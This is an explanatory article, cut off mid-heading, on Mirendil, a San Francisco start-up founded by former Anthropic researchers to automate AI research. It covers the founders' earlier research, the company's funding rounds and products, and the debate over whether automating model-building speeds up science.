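# Mirendil, the AI research company founded by former Anthropic researchers

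## What Mirendil is, and the ideas needed to follow its story

Mirendil is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It builds AI systems that do the work of AI researchers, and it wants scientists and engineers in other fields to use those systems to make their own AI models. Chief executive Behnam Neyshabur and chief technology officer Harsh Mehta are former researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their co-founders are Shayan Salehian, who came from Elon Musk's xAI, and Tara Rezaei, a former student researcher at OpenAI. The whole team had 20 people at the company's launch in June 2026, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026).

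The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* counts Mirendil among the "neo-labs", journalists' term for specialised start-ups whose founders left the major AI companies. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are better-known examples.

By December 2026 Mirendil had raised $1.2 billion and announced three pieces of technology. Mirendil-Base is a model that predicts computer code. Fern is a version trained further for coding and research, and it can take in very long inputs. Lor is a platform on which hundreds of AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps) write code and run experiments. Most people cannot use any of this yet. In mid-November Lor was free but invitation-only, and the company listed Fern as "coming soon" (EconoTimes, *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools*, 2026). Neither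 had a date for general release. Two larger models related to Mirendil-Base were still in training in late October, according to 杨's *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (2026). Rojas noted that the company had not disclosed any revenue as of 22 November.

### Timeline

- **December 2025:** Neyshabur and Mehta leave Anthropic.
- **March 2026:** The Information publishes the first press report on Mirendil, as a company that will apply AI to biology and materials science.
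- **24 June 2026:** Mirendil launches publicly and announces a $200 million seed round.
- **August 2026:** Mirendil signs a multi-year computing agreement with Google Cloud.
- **21 October 2026:** Mirendil announces Mirendil-Base.
- **26 October 2026:** Mirendil announces Fern.
- **By 12 November 2026:** Mirendil introduces Lor and opens it to invited users.
- **12 November 2026:** Mirendil announces a $1 billion Series A.

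Mirendil (2026) wrote in its funding announcement that it had shared its first results, including Lor, "over the past three weeks", so Lor appeared sometime between 21 October and 12 November.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a piece of text. Almost everything Mirendil has published is about how to make one, so it helps to know the steps.

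Developers begin with a very large collection of text, code or both. They throw a lot of it away, because raw web pages contain duplicates, spam and gibberish. For instance, the French research institute Inria used a classifier, a neural network trained to grade the quality of a document, to filter the text for a family of French and English models. Inria released the models along with the whole recipe for making them, which *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes.

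A model does not read letters or words. It reads **tokens**, units that are usually a few characters long, and a separate program cuts the text into them. Take this line of code, from a program that works out a customer's bill:

`total = price * quantity`

It might become five tokens: `total`, `=`, `price`, `*` and `quantity`. A common word tends to get its own token, while a rare name such as `quantityOnHand` would probably split into several.

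Next comes **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Suppose the training program feeds the model the first four tokens of the line above. The model returns a probability for every token it knows. Perhaps it gives 50% to `quantity`, 10% to `rate`, and spreads the rest over thousands of others. The training program then checks what actually came next, which was `quantity`, and scores the guess with a number called the loss:

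loss = −log₂(probability given to the correct token)

A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit. With 90% on `quantity`, the loss would have been 0.15 bits, and with 1% it would have been 6.6 bits. So the loss is small when the model is unsure and large when it confidently predicts the wrong token. Nobody needs to label the data by hand, since the text itself contains the right answer.

Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's **parameters**, the huge set of numbers that determine how it turns the tokens it receives into probabilities. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. After each batch of guesses, the training program works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made the loss smaller, then nudges it that way. At the start the parameters are random, and so are the guesses. After billions of guesses, the model has learned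 that prices often go with quantities, that an open bracket needs a closing one, and that a variable defined ten lines earlier is likely to appear again.

One person can now pretrain a small language model for about $1,000. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours, using eight rented chips. It scores well above OpenAI's old GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over a set of test tasks. The Inria models have up to 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Mirendil says Mirendil-Base has between 100 and 500 billion parameters.

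The bill climbs quickly because both numbers count. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in pretraining at about six operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

That comes to roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations for Vergnes's model. For a model with 24 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, it is about 2.9 × 10²³, nearly 200 times as many. The rule applies to models that use every parameter on every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so they need fewer operations than the rule gives. AI companies call this computing power "compute", and it is one of their main expenses.

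Pretraining produces a **base model**, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Given the prompt "Write a function that adds two numbers", it may well continue with "Write a function that multiplies two numbers", because such lines often appear in lists of exercises on the web. The documentation for *ALIA 40b*, a multilingual model, makes the usual distinction between base versions, which are for generating text or further training, and versions trained to follow instructions, which can serve as general assistants.

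**Post-training** turns a base model into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. Developers can train the model to predict good answers to many example requests. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the training program makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Code suits this well because a computer can run the model's program to test whether it works. Mirendil made Fern by post-training a base model called Mirendil-Base.

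The distinction matters for reading test results. A base model's score at predicting code shows how well pretraining went, but not whether the model could find and fix a bug after post-training.

### Agents and the context window

A post-trained model can answer a question in one go. An **agent** is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An agent asked to fix the billing program might open the file, change the line, run the program, read the error message, and try something else. Ordinary software carries out each action the model writes down and feeds the result back to the model as more text.

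Agents can keep this up for a long time and easily produce a lot of code, but somebody still has to find out whether it works. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a system of coding agents that its developers had set to building a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. When the project was announced, its automatic checks were failing and it had no instructions for building the browser. The developers seem to have dealt with both problems within a few days.

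Long tasks are limited by the **context window**, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Everything the agent has read and done so far has to fit inside it, including the instructions, files, error messages and its own earlier attempts. The software must cut or summarise whatever does not fit. In the earlier line of code, the model can easily guess the variable name `quantity` if the part of the file where the programmer named it is still in the window. Otherwise, the model must rely on what programmers usually write.

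Fern accepts up to ten million tokens, ten times the context window of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that Gemini's one million tokens are enough for ten copies of the first Harry Potter book.

A model's parameters hold what it learned in training, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its context window holds the material for the current task and starts empty with each new one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks much longer windows could partly make up for the fixed parameters by letting a deployed model keep drawing on new material without retraining.

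### AI for science and automated AI research

**AI for science** means using AI to produce findings in fields such as biology, chemistry and materials science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the standard example. It predicts the shape a protein folds into from the protein's sequence of amino acids.

**Automated AI research** means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, such as designing experiments, writing training code and reading results. What comes out is a better model, or a better way of training one. A small and very clear example is autoresearch, a free tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gives an agent the code for training a small language model on a single chip, and the agent then goes round a loop, which the programming-tutorial site freeCodeCamp sets out:

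1. Edit the training code.
2. Train the small model.
3. Read the loss.
4. Decide what to do about the result, and start again.

Karpathy left it running for about two days. The agent ran roughly 700 experiments, or one every four minutes, and found about 20 changes that improved the model. Around 97% of the experiments did not improve the model. A person would find this work tedious, but an agent can keep going overnight, and the 20 improvements added up when combined.

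Some people compared autoresearch to AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning models automatically. AutoML systems tend to pick their changes at random or by a kind of artificial evolution, whereas an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what might help (Fortune, 2026). Karpathy called one well-known branch of AutoML "totally useless by comparison".

Mirendil works on automating AI research, with the eventual aim of serving science. Neyshabur calls the product "AI for AI for science" in an interview quoted in 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) gives the example of a robotics team that wants early notice when one of its machines slips out of alignment. The team's engineers choose which signs should trigger a warning and how to check the model on the real machine, while AI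 agents write the training code and run the experiments on the team's data.

**Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of improvement better. Autoresearch does not meet the second, harder part of this definition, because a separate and far more capable model runs the experiments, and that model is unchanged after 700 of them. To meet it, the improved model would have to take over the research and do it better than the model it replaced.

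SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) reports that Mirendil named a goal close to this at its launch, an AI system that can upgrade itself without human help. The company does not claim to have built such a system. According to 杨, the Mirendil-Base team stressed that their project was not a fully autonomous, self-improving system.

### Funding rounds and valuations

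A start-up usually raises money by selling new shares to investors. The **seed round** is the first main sale and the **Series A** is the second. A typical seed round brings in a few million dollars. Both of Mirendil's rounds were far larger than usual for their stage.

Each round also sets a price for the whole company, called its **valuation**. The **pre-money** valuation is the price before the new cash arrives, and the **post-money** valuation is that price plus the new cash. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mirendil sold $200 million of shares in its seed round at a $1 billion valuation. If the $1 billion is post-money, the new investors own 200/1,000 of the company, or 20%. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $1.2 billion after the round, and they own 200/1,200, or about 17%.

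A company's valuation is what all its shares would cost at the price investors paid for theirs, so it is larger than the amount they invested. Mirendil did not publish a valuation for its Series A. The $5 billion figure in most press accounts comes from The Wall Street Journal, which got it from people familiar with the deal, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

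## The founders' research at Google and Anthropic, 2019 to 2025

Neyshabur and Mehta met in 2019, when Mehta, who worked at Google, sent an unsolicited email to Neyshabur, who had just joined the company. Mehta recalls that Neyshabur already had a reputation in AI, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in 智东西's *估值68亿！前Anthropic员工拿下融资，英伟达投了* (2026). Models could not do much at the time, but both thought AI might eventually speed up science.

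Neyshabur had worked mostly on theory until then. His 2017 doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, dealt with why trained neural networks usually do well on examples they have never seen, which researchers call **generalisation**. This is puzzling because a large network often has more parameters than training examples, so it could memorise every example and learn nothing else. The publication list on his home page also contains some biology, including a 2018 paper on using protein sequences to predict which proteins interact.

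The same list has three papers that Neyshabur and Mehta wrote together. The first, *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020), was also about generalisation. It showed that the size of the random numbers a network starts with can determine whether it learns a general pattern or memorises its training set.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a training method based on an idea about generalisation. Neyshabur, but not Mehta, was one of its four authors.

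The training loss is like a landscape where each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. Training moves the parameters downhill until they reach the bottom of a valley. A tiny change to the parameters raises the loss a lot in a narrow valley but hardly at all in a wide one. New data gives a slightly different landscape, so a model at the bottom of a narrow valley may have a much higher loss on that data.

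Here is a toy example with one parameter, w, measured from the bottom of each valley. The narrow valley has a loss of 100w², and the wide one has a loss of 0.1 + w². Ordinary training prefers the narrow valley, because its lowest point is 0 rather than 0.1. But within a distance of 0.1 from the bottom, the loss gets as high as 1.00 in the narrow valley and only 0.11 in the wide one. SAM judges a position by that worst nearby value, so it prefers the wide valley:

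minimise over w: the largest L(w + ε) with |ε| ≤ ρ

L is the training loss, w now stands for all the parameters (also called weights), and ρ (rho) sets how far away to look. Searching the whole neighbourhood for its worst point would take far too long. SAM uses a shortcut based on the gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Over a short distance, the loss rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, so the worst point should lie roughly that way. Each update has two steps:

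1. Compute the gradient g at w, and move uphill to w + ρ · g/|g|.
2. Compute the gradient at that new point, go back to w, and use the new gradient to update w in the usual downhill direction.

Suppose there are two parameters and g is (3, 4). Its length |g| is 5, so with ρ = 0.05 the first step moves the parameters by (0.03, 0.04).

The second gradient depends on the direction of the first, so the program has to compute them one after the other. Because gradients take up most of the computation in training, each SAM update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

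Foret and colleagues tested SAM on image recognition. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, it cut one network's error rate from 2.2% to 1.6%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it cut the error rate of a network called ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%. The biggest gains came when the researchers randomly changed training labels. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, accuracy on test images was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM.

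In the CIFAR tests, ordinary training ran for up to twice as many passes through the data to make up for SAM's extra computation. On ImageNet, SAM did not always do better for the same amount of computation. ResNet-50, a smaller network, had an error rate of 22.5% after 100 passes with SAM and 22.3% after 200 ordinary passes, which took about as much computation. SAM did better in longer runs, where ordinary training stopped improving or got worse.

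Why SAM works is less clear. An earlier study that Neyshabur co-wrote had compared 40 measures and found that one based on sharpness tracked generalisation best. But Dinh and colleagues had argued in 2017 that networks in sharp valleys can also generalise well. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the shape of the valley but not the predictions. Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a mathematical guarantee for sharpness measured over the whole training set, but in their experiments the method worked better when they measured sharpness on small groups of examples, so the guarantee does not fully explain SAM's success.

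Researchers are still working on the method. *SAMPa* (2024) changes it so that two processors can compute the two gradients in parallel, which saves time but not computing power. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) offers an implementation meant to follow the original aim more closely.

### Minerva

By the early 2020s, Neyshabur's main interest had moved to reasoning in language models, according to his Google profile. He co-led a Google team called Blueshift and dates his goal of building an "AI Scientist/Engineer" to 2021. The team's best-known model is Minerva, built to answer questions in mathematics and science. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes Minerva and lists Neyshabur as one of four people who led the work.

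The Minerva team took PaLM, Google's general language model at the time, and continued training it on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The method was simple, but cleaning the pages was hard. The team kept the formulas intact, whereas ordinary cleaning programs strip out the code that displays them and leave gaps in the sentences.

They tested Minerva on MATH, a set of about 12,000 school mathematics problems, many from competitions. One problem was to find where a line crosses the y-axis if it is parallel to y = 4x + 6 and passes through (5, 10). The model wrote out the steps and gave the correct answer, −10.

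The researchers also used **majority voting**, in which the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness, and the most common final answer is chosen. Suppose the correct answer is −10, and 20 out of 64 attempts reach it while the other 44 are scattered over 30 different wrong answers. Majority voting then selects −10, even though most attempts were wrong. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually only one right answer. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

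| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%. The table also shows how much the choice of training text mattered, since the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had over 60 times as many parameters. The gains were smaller on GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, where the extra training took the largest model only from 56.5% to 58.8% without voting. The scores counted only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning got full marks.

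All of this is far behind the current state of the art. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which Yi Tay helped train, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. By late 2026 AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

Neyshabur also worked on *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which comes closer to the idea of AI improving AI. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, an automatic check removed the wrong ones, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They could repeat this cycle a few times, but people still supplied the problems and the checks.

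### Gated state spaces

*Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces* (Mehta, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is the joint paper with the clearest link to long inputs. Neyshabur was the last of its four authors. Most language models use attention, which compares each token with the others in the input, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The paper tests a different kind of layer, which carries forward a running summary of the input instead.

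The summary is called the state. At each token, the layer updates the state and reads an output from it:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state

The model learns values that determine A, B and C during training. When B and C are 1 and the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the state shows how much of the first input remains. If A is 0.9, the state goes 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and almost nothing is left after 100 more tokens. If A is 0.99, about 37% is left. A real layer keeps many of these state values, so some can fade quickly and others slowly.

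Going through the tokens one by one takes little computation but is slow on AI chips, which are built to do many calculations at once. However, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. With A = 0.9, the latest input has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, can compute all these sums together. For an input of L tokens, the work grows in proportion to L × log L, whereas attention's grows in proportion to L². Going from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 multiplies L² by 256 but L × log L by only about 21.

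In 2022, existing state-space layers trained more slowly on Google's chips than Mehta and colleagues expected. The researchers sped up training by shrinking the input to a quarter of its width before the computationally intensive step. Their layer then multiplies the result by a second, wider version of the input, a step called gating. The new layer trained two to three times as fast as the one it was based on.

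The researchers trained their models on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, then tested them on up to 65,000. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. As the input grew from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens, the basic model's perplexity fell from 12.84 to 12.47 on books and from 2.35 to 2.12 on computer code, so it was using text beyond the length it had trained on.

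A larger version, however, deteriorated on long stretches of code. The team also built a hybrid that included some attention layers, each covering 512 tokens at a time. It did better than the plain version at 4,000 tokens, but its perplexity on mathematics papers (lower is better) rose from 2.51 at 4,000 tokens to 125.2 at 65,000. The paper does not establish the cause. All of these models had fewer than 400 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

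State-space models became much better known after Gu and Dao introduced Mamba in 2023. Mamba's layers adjust what they keep according to the input. Several developers have since combined such layers with attention, in a similar way to the 2022 hybrid. The 2022 paper shows that Mirendil's founders were working on long inputs four years before Fern, but it is not evidence of how Fern is built.

### Anthropic

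Both founders moved to Anthropic in late 2024. Neyshabur became a principal research scientist and co-led a team called Discovery. According to Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, the team's long-term goal is to build "an AI scientist", a system that can do the extended reasoning needed for new scientific work.

When Anthropic placed that advertisement, the team was concentrating on the more mundane task of getting models to use computers by looking at a screen, clicking and typing, as a person would. Anthropic said it chose this work because using a computer is good practice for long tasks and because a lot of scientific work depends on it. For example, a model may need to use a laboratory's software to run an experiment it has planned.

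The team continued after Neyshabur left. Three months later, in March 2026, Anthropic advertised a job on it, *Research Engineer, Discovery*, with the same goal and a salary of $350,000 to $850,000.

Mehta's work at Anthropic is closer to what Mirendil does now, but there is less public evidence about it. The Decoder gives Mehta's title as senior research scientist. Most of the other evidence comes from posts praising the founders, which the two firms that led Mirendil's seed round published on launch day. Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), writing for Andreessen Horowitz in *Investing in Mirendil*, say that Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated AI research, at first as "a team of one". Hamid (2026), writing for Kleiner Perkins in *Mirendil: Building the system that builds systems*, makes the broader claim that Mehta started and led Anthropic's whole effort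 in this area. The next day, SiliconANGLE reported more modestly that Mehta "helped launch" the work.

These accounts are compatible, because an early builder of an internal tool could easily have been its only builder. But the investors own part of Mirendil and benefit if its founders look impressive. Their posts also omit details an outsider would need to judge the platform, such as which experiments it ran or how much time it saved.

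The Minerva paper and Neyshabur's home page support Hamid's account of Neyshabur's part in Minerva, Blueshift and the Discovery team. Hamid also says that both founders helped drive pretraining and mathematical and coding work for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Neyshabur's home page confirms that he was a Gemini team lead, but Hamid is the only source for Mehta's role. Hamid is also the only source for the claim that Neyshabur co-led the computer-use work behind Claude. Anthropic's advertisement shows that Neyshabur's team worked on it but doesn't name who led it.

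The two left Anthropic in December 2025, after little more than a year. The company had just released Claude Opus 4.5, which could handle much more complicated agent tasks than its predecessors, according to 智东西.

### Shayan Salehian and Tara Rezaei

Shayan Salehian left xAI two months later. In a post of 7 February 2026, quoted in TechCrunch's *Senior engineers, including co-founders, exit xAI amid controversy* (2026), he wrote that he was leaving "to start something new" after more than seven years at Twitter (later X) and xAI. At least nine engineers, two of them xAI co-founders, announced their departures in about a week. AIChief, a site that relayed TechCrunch's reporting, describes Salehian's work as product infrastructure and the behaviour of models after post-training. Hamid, an investor, adds reasoning and the software that agents run on, and says in praise of Salehian that he took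 charge of "whatever was most critical".

Tara Rezaei was 23 when Mirendil launched and had graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. FundUp, a directory of start-ups, lists Rezaei's time at OpenAI as an internship. Both investors mention an Olympiad medal but give neither the subject nor the year.

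## From a science company to a company that automates AI research, March to June 2026

In March 2026, Mirendil sounded like a company that would do science itself. The Information's *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation* reported that the founders were in talks to raise $175 million. Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins were discussing leading the round together. According to people who had spoken to the founders, the company aimed to use AI for research and development in fields such as biology and materials science.

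The article also mentioned that such start-ups develop "specialized AI models", but it did not say what Mirendil would sell. The company drew interest partly because its founders came from Anthropic, which had lost relatively few researchers in recent years, while many had left OpenAI, Google and Meta to start companies.

### The seed round

Mirendil announced on 24 June that it had closed the deal, raising $200 million from the same two lead investors at about the same $1 billion valuation. The amount was slightly more than the March figure. The company had about 20 technical staff, according to 智东西, and planned to release a model and a product within months. Dina called the round one of the largest seed rounds in the sector to date, and striking for a company with no product.

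SiliconANGLE found nothing about Mirendil's technology on the company's website, so it turned to the job adverts. According to one, the company would develop new kinds of attention for language models. Another mentioned "sandboxes" for reinforcement learning, closed-off environments where a model can practise tasks.

Nvidia seems to have invested after the other seed investors but before Mirendil's public launch in June. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Mirendil disclosed a "subsequent investment" from Nvidia at the launch, without giving an amount. Rojas also writes that Nvidia joined later. Dina and SiliconANGLE list Nvidia among the seed investors, but they seem to have treated everything announced that day as one round. It is unclear whether Nvidia's money is part of the $200 million or came on top of it.

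Sources also disagree about when the company began. 智东西, which drew on Mirendil's announcement and a Wall Street Journal interview, gives March 2026. Fundup's *About Mirendil* gives late 2025, around the time Neyshabur and Mehta left Anthropic. That directory entry also dates the announcement of a $175 million seed round to 13 March, when the investors were still negotiating, so it is a weak source for dates. March 2026 is better supported, but the founders must have been planning for some time before that, since they were already discussing a billion-dollar valuation that month.

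### Whether the plan changed

The two descriptions of Mirendil look quite different side by side.

| | First report, March 2026 | Launch, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI works on | Biology, materials science and similar fields | AI research |
| Who does the science | Mirendil, if read literally | Mirendil's customers |
| What Mirendil offers | Not stated | A system for building models |
| Seed funding | $175 million, under discussion | $200 million, completed |

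Neyshabur called the June version "AI for AI for science". In the interview that 智东西 relays, Neyshabur's example was a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease. A company doing AI for science would build that model itself, while Mirendil would supply the tools for a customer to build it.

The best evidence on whether the founders changed their minds is a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, ML Systems*, that was online by 8 May, almost seven weeks before the launch. In it, Mirendil already said its first goal was to "democratize frontier AI R&D across scientific disciplines". It used nearly the same words in its November funding announcement. So any change of plan must have happened within about eight weeks of the first press report.

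Andreessen Horowitz also published a podcast interview with the founders on launch day. According to Summify's *The Case for AI That Improves Itself* (2026), an automated summary of the episode, they said they started Mirendil because they wanted to speed up science and thought the big AI companies were drifting away from that goal. They saw AI that can do AI research as the shortest path to faster progress in every field, and contrasted this plan with building an AI scientist that does a human scientist's job.

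The March report probably described the company's goal but not how it planned to reach it. Someone who heard the founders talk about accelerating biology with specialised models could easily have summed up the company that way. Mehta's work at Anthropic on automating research also fits the June plan better than the March one.

This is still a guess. A company that does biology makes money from discoveries and needs biologists and laboratories, which a company that sells research tools doesn't need. The founders could therefore have started with the biology plan and dropped it while talking to investors. The November announcement leaves open a return to that plan, since it expresses the hope of helping science "in a more direct way than we've done before".

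### The argument for automating AI research first

The founders and their investors give roughly the same argument for the June plan:

1. Scientists need AI models made for their own problems.
2. Building those models takes AI engineers, who are scarce and expensive.
3. AI systems can increasingly do that engineering.
4. So automating the engineering would help every field that needs such models.

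Dina's example is a university biology laboratory that wants a drug-target model but has no machine-learning team. A drug's target is the molecule it acts on, usually a protein. Suppose the laboratory wants to predict which chemical compounds will attach to which proteins, and it has already measured 20,000 pairs. The project might go like this:

1. The biologists decide what the model should predict and which mistakes would be costly.
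2. Someone divides the measurements into a training set and a test set.
3. Someone takes an existing model of proteins and trains it further on the laboratory's data.
4. Someone tries hundreds of variations and compares their scores.
5. The biologists test the most promising compounds in the laboratory and add the results to the data.

Mirendil wants AI agents to do steps 2 to 4, which are less routine than they look. Compounds often come in families whose members differ by only an atom or two. If one goes into the training set and a very similar one into the test set, the model can score well by copying the answer, then fail on an unfamiliar compound. A biologist with no machine learning experience could easily miss this, and so could a careless agent.

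**Do scientists need their own models?** People usually cite AlphaFold as evidence that specialised models are worth having. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues on its website that science funders could get more models like it for other problems. But a scientist who needs a specialised model may not need to build one. SandboxAQ, which split off from Alphabet in 2022, makes models for drug and materials research, trained on laboratory data and scientific equations. Its customers had to hire specialised scientists and write complex code to use them, according to Gormley (2026), in *SandboxAQ Wants to Make Its Models Easier to Use*. To address this, SandboxAQ connected the models to Claude. A laboratory whose question fits one of these models could use it through a chatbot instead of training its own.

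General models are also getting better at specialised work. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it tested whether the model could design molecules that attach tightly to a chosen protein. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that the model proposed 12 molecules with a hit rate of 50%, compared with the usual 10% to 15% for protein-design projects. Twelve is a small sample, but if the true rate were 15%, six or more hits would turn up in only about one in 200 such tests. A bigger worry is that some proteins are much easier to design for than others, so the comparison may not be fair.

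Bornstein and Aubakirova offer Cursor, a coding tool, as a counterexample. Its developers began with other companies' models, then built their own on top of open ones, and now pretrain models at SpaceX. The two investors write that the product got better and made more economic sense at each stage. That is decent evidence that building your own model can be worthwhile, but Cursor works in software, where a computer can check many answers in seconds. Very few biology laboratories can check their results that quickly. The investors accept that many organisations will not need to pretrain anything, and argue only that most would benefit from running experiments and adjusting an existing model's parameters.

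Hamid exaggerates in writing that any laboratory using AI for drug discovery, chemistry, biology or robotics today "has to become a frontier AI lab first". The drug-target laboratory needs to adapt a modest existing model, which takes one or two capable people and some rented chips. But those people are hard to hire. Anthropic paid just over $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old company with fewer than 10 staff, nearly all former computational biology researchers at the drug company Genentech, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. That is more than $40 million per person, which no university can match.

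The founders think their technology could shrink AI research teams from hundreds of people to as few as two, according to Summify. That would save a company training a frontier model a lot of money. The biology laboratory never had hundreds of AI researchers, so the technology would instead let it do a project it would otherwise have abandoned.

**Can AI do the engineering?** By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code, according to 智东西. Bornstein and Aubakirova write that Mirendil's system must also learn to propose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The founders pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work longer than Sonnet 3.5 before a person had to step in. They had no results of their own to show until October.

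Judging results is where I would expect an automated system to go wrong without anyone noticing.

Suppose the agents train 500 equally good versions of the drug-target model, and luck typically shifts each test score by about one percentage point. The highest score will be about three points above the average by chance. If an agent picks that version and reports its score, the apparent improvement is just luck. The standard remedy is to set aside some data that nobody uses until the end, then score the chosen version on it.

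The last step of the argument, that automation would help every field, does not hold in the many fields where building the model isn't what slows scientists down.

### Experiments and data

AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures because experimenters had spent decades working them out. IFP's article says that the requirements for more models like it "primarily center on sophisticated scientific datasets". *Who's working on it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes such models as "piggybacking" on existing data.

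The drug-target laboratory's project might take a year, with four months to build the model and eight months of experiments. If agents cut the four months to nothing, the project would still take eight months. It would be 1.5 times as fast, and faster engineering by the agents could not shorten it further.

Sometimes nobody has measured the right thing. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century. Farr found that more people died in low-lying districts and blamed bad air collecting there. More people actually died there because those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A model trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because the records had no variable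 for it.

Djajadikerta sees a milder version of this in GNoME, a Google DeepMind model that predicted 2.2 million new materials in 2023. Most were known structures with one element swapped for a similar one.

Unlike Mirendil, some companies do the experiments themselves. Periodic Labs raised $300 million to build AI scientists and automated laboratories that produce new data in physics, chemistry and materials science, according to Andreessen Horowitz's website. The firm also led that round, so it has invested in both approaches. Periodic's founders have similar backgrounds to Mirendil's. *Building an AI Physicist* (Midha, Fedus and Cubuk, 2025) describes Liam Fedus as a former head of post-training research at OpenAI and Ekin Dogus Cubuk as the former head of materials science and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. Lila Sciences, another American start-up, also combines AI models with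 automated laboratories.

Anthropic, the founders' former employer, now does some of what the press first expected from Mirendil. In June 2026 it announced its own early-stage drug programmes for neglected diseases, according to a news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. It also launched Claude Science, a research tool connected to more than 60 scientific databases. By September it had opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Claude will control robots that do some of the work. Deutscher, citing Reuters, reports that the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically" and that Anthropic plans to give some laboratory work to outside partners. Anthropic also has separate partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose scientists are to use Claude to plan and run experiments.

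A company with its own laboratory can decide what to measure and train on data that nobody else has, but it has to pay for equipment and staff in each field it enters. Mirendil avoids that expense and could in principle serve a robotics team and a chemistry department with the same system. However, it depends on the data its customers already have or can collect.

The best reply to the objection is that a good model reduces the number of experiments. If the drug-target laboratory needs six compounds that work, it must test roughly 40 to 60 at a hit rate of 10% to 15%, but only about 12 at 50%. If the time spent on experiments falls in proportion, the eight months become about two. Building models faster then matters a great deal, because it helps the laboratory reach the better hit rate sooner.

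This reply works well when tests are quick and the laboratory already has enough data to train a good model. Some laboratories do, since scientific datasets hold far more information than traditional methods can extract, according to IFP's article. The reply works less well for a disease like Alzheimer's, which develops over many years, because checking a prediction about a person's risk can take just as long. The founders' broader answer, as Summify gives it, is that other constraints will become easier to deal with once intelligence is no longer the bottleneck. That may be true, but it is more a hope than an argument. Even if an AI researcher in Farr's London might have suggested looking at the water, somebody would still have had to collect a sample and examine it under a microscope.

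### Why large AI companies do not sell such a system

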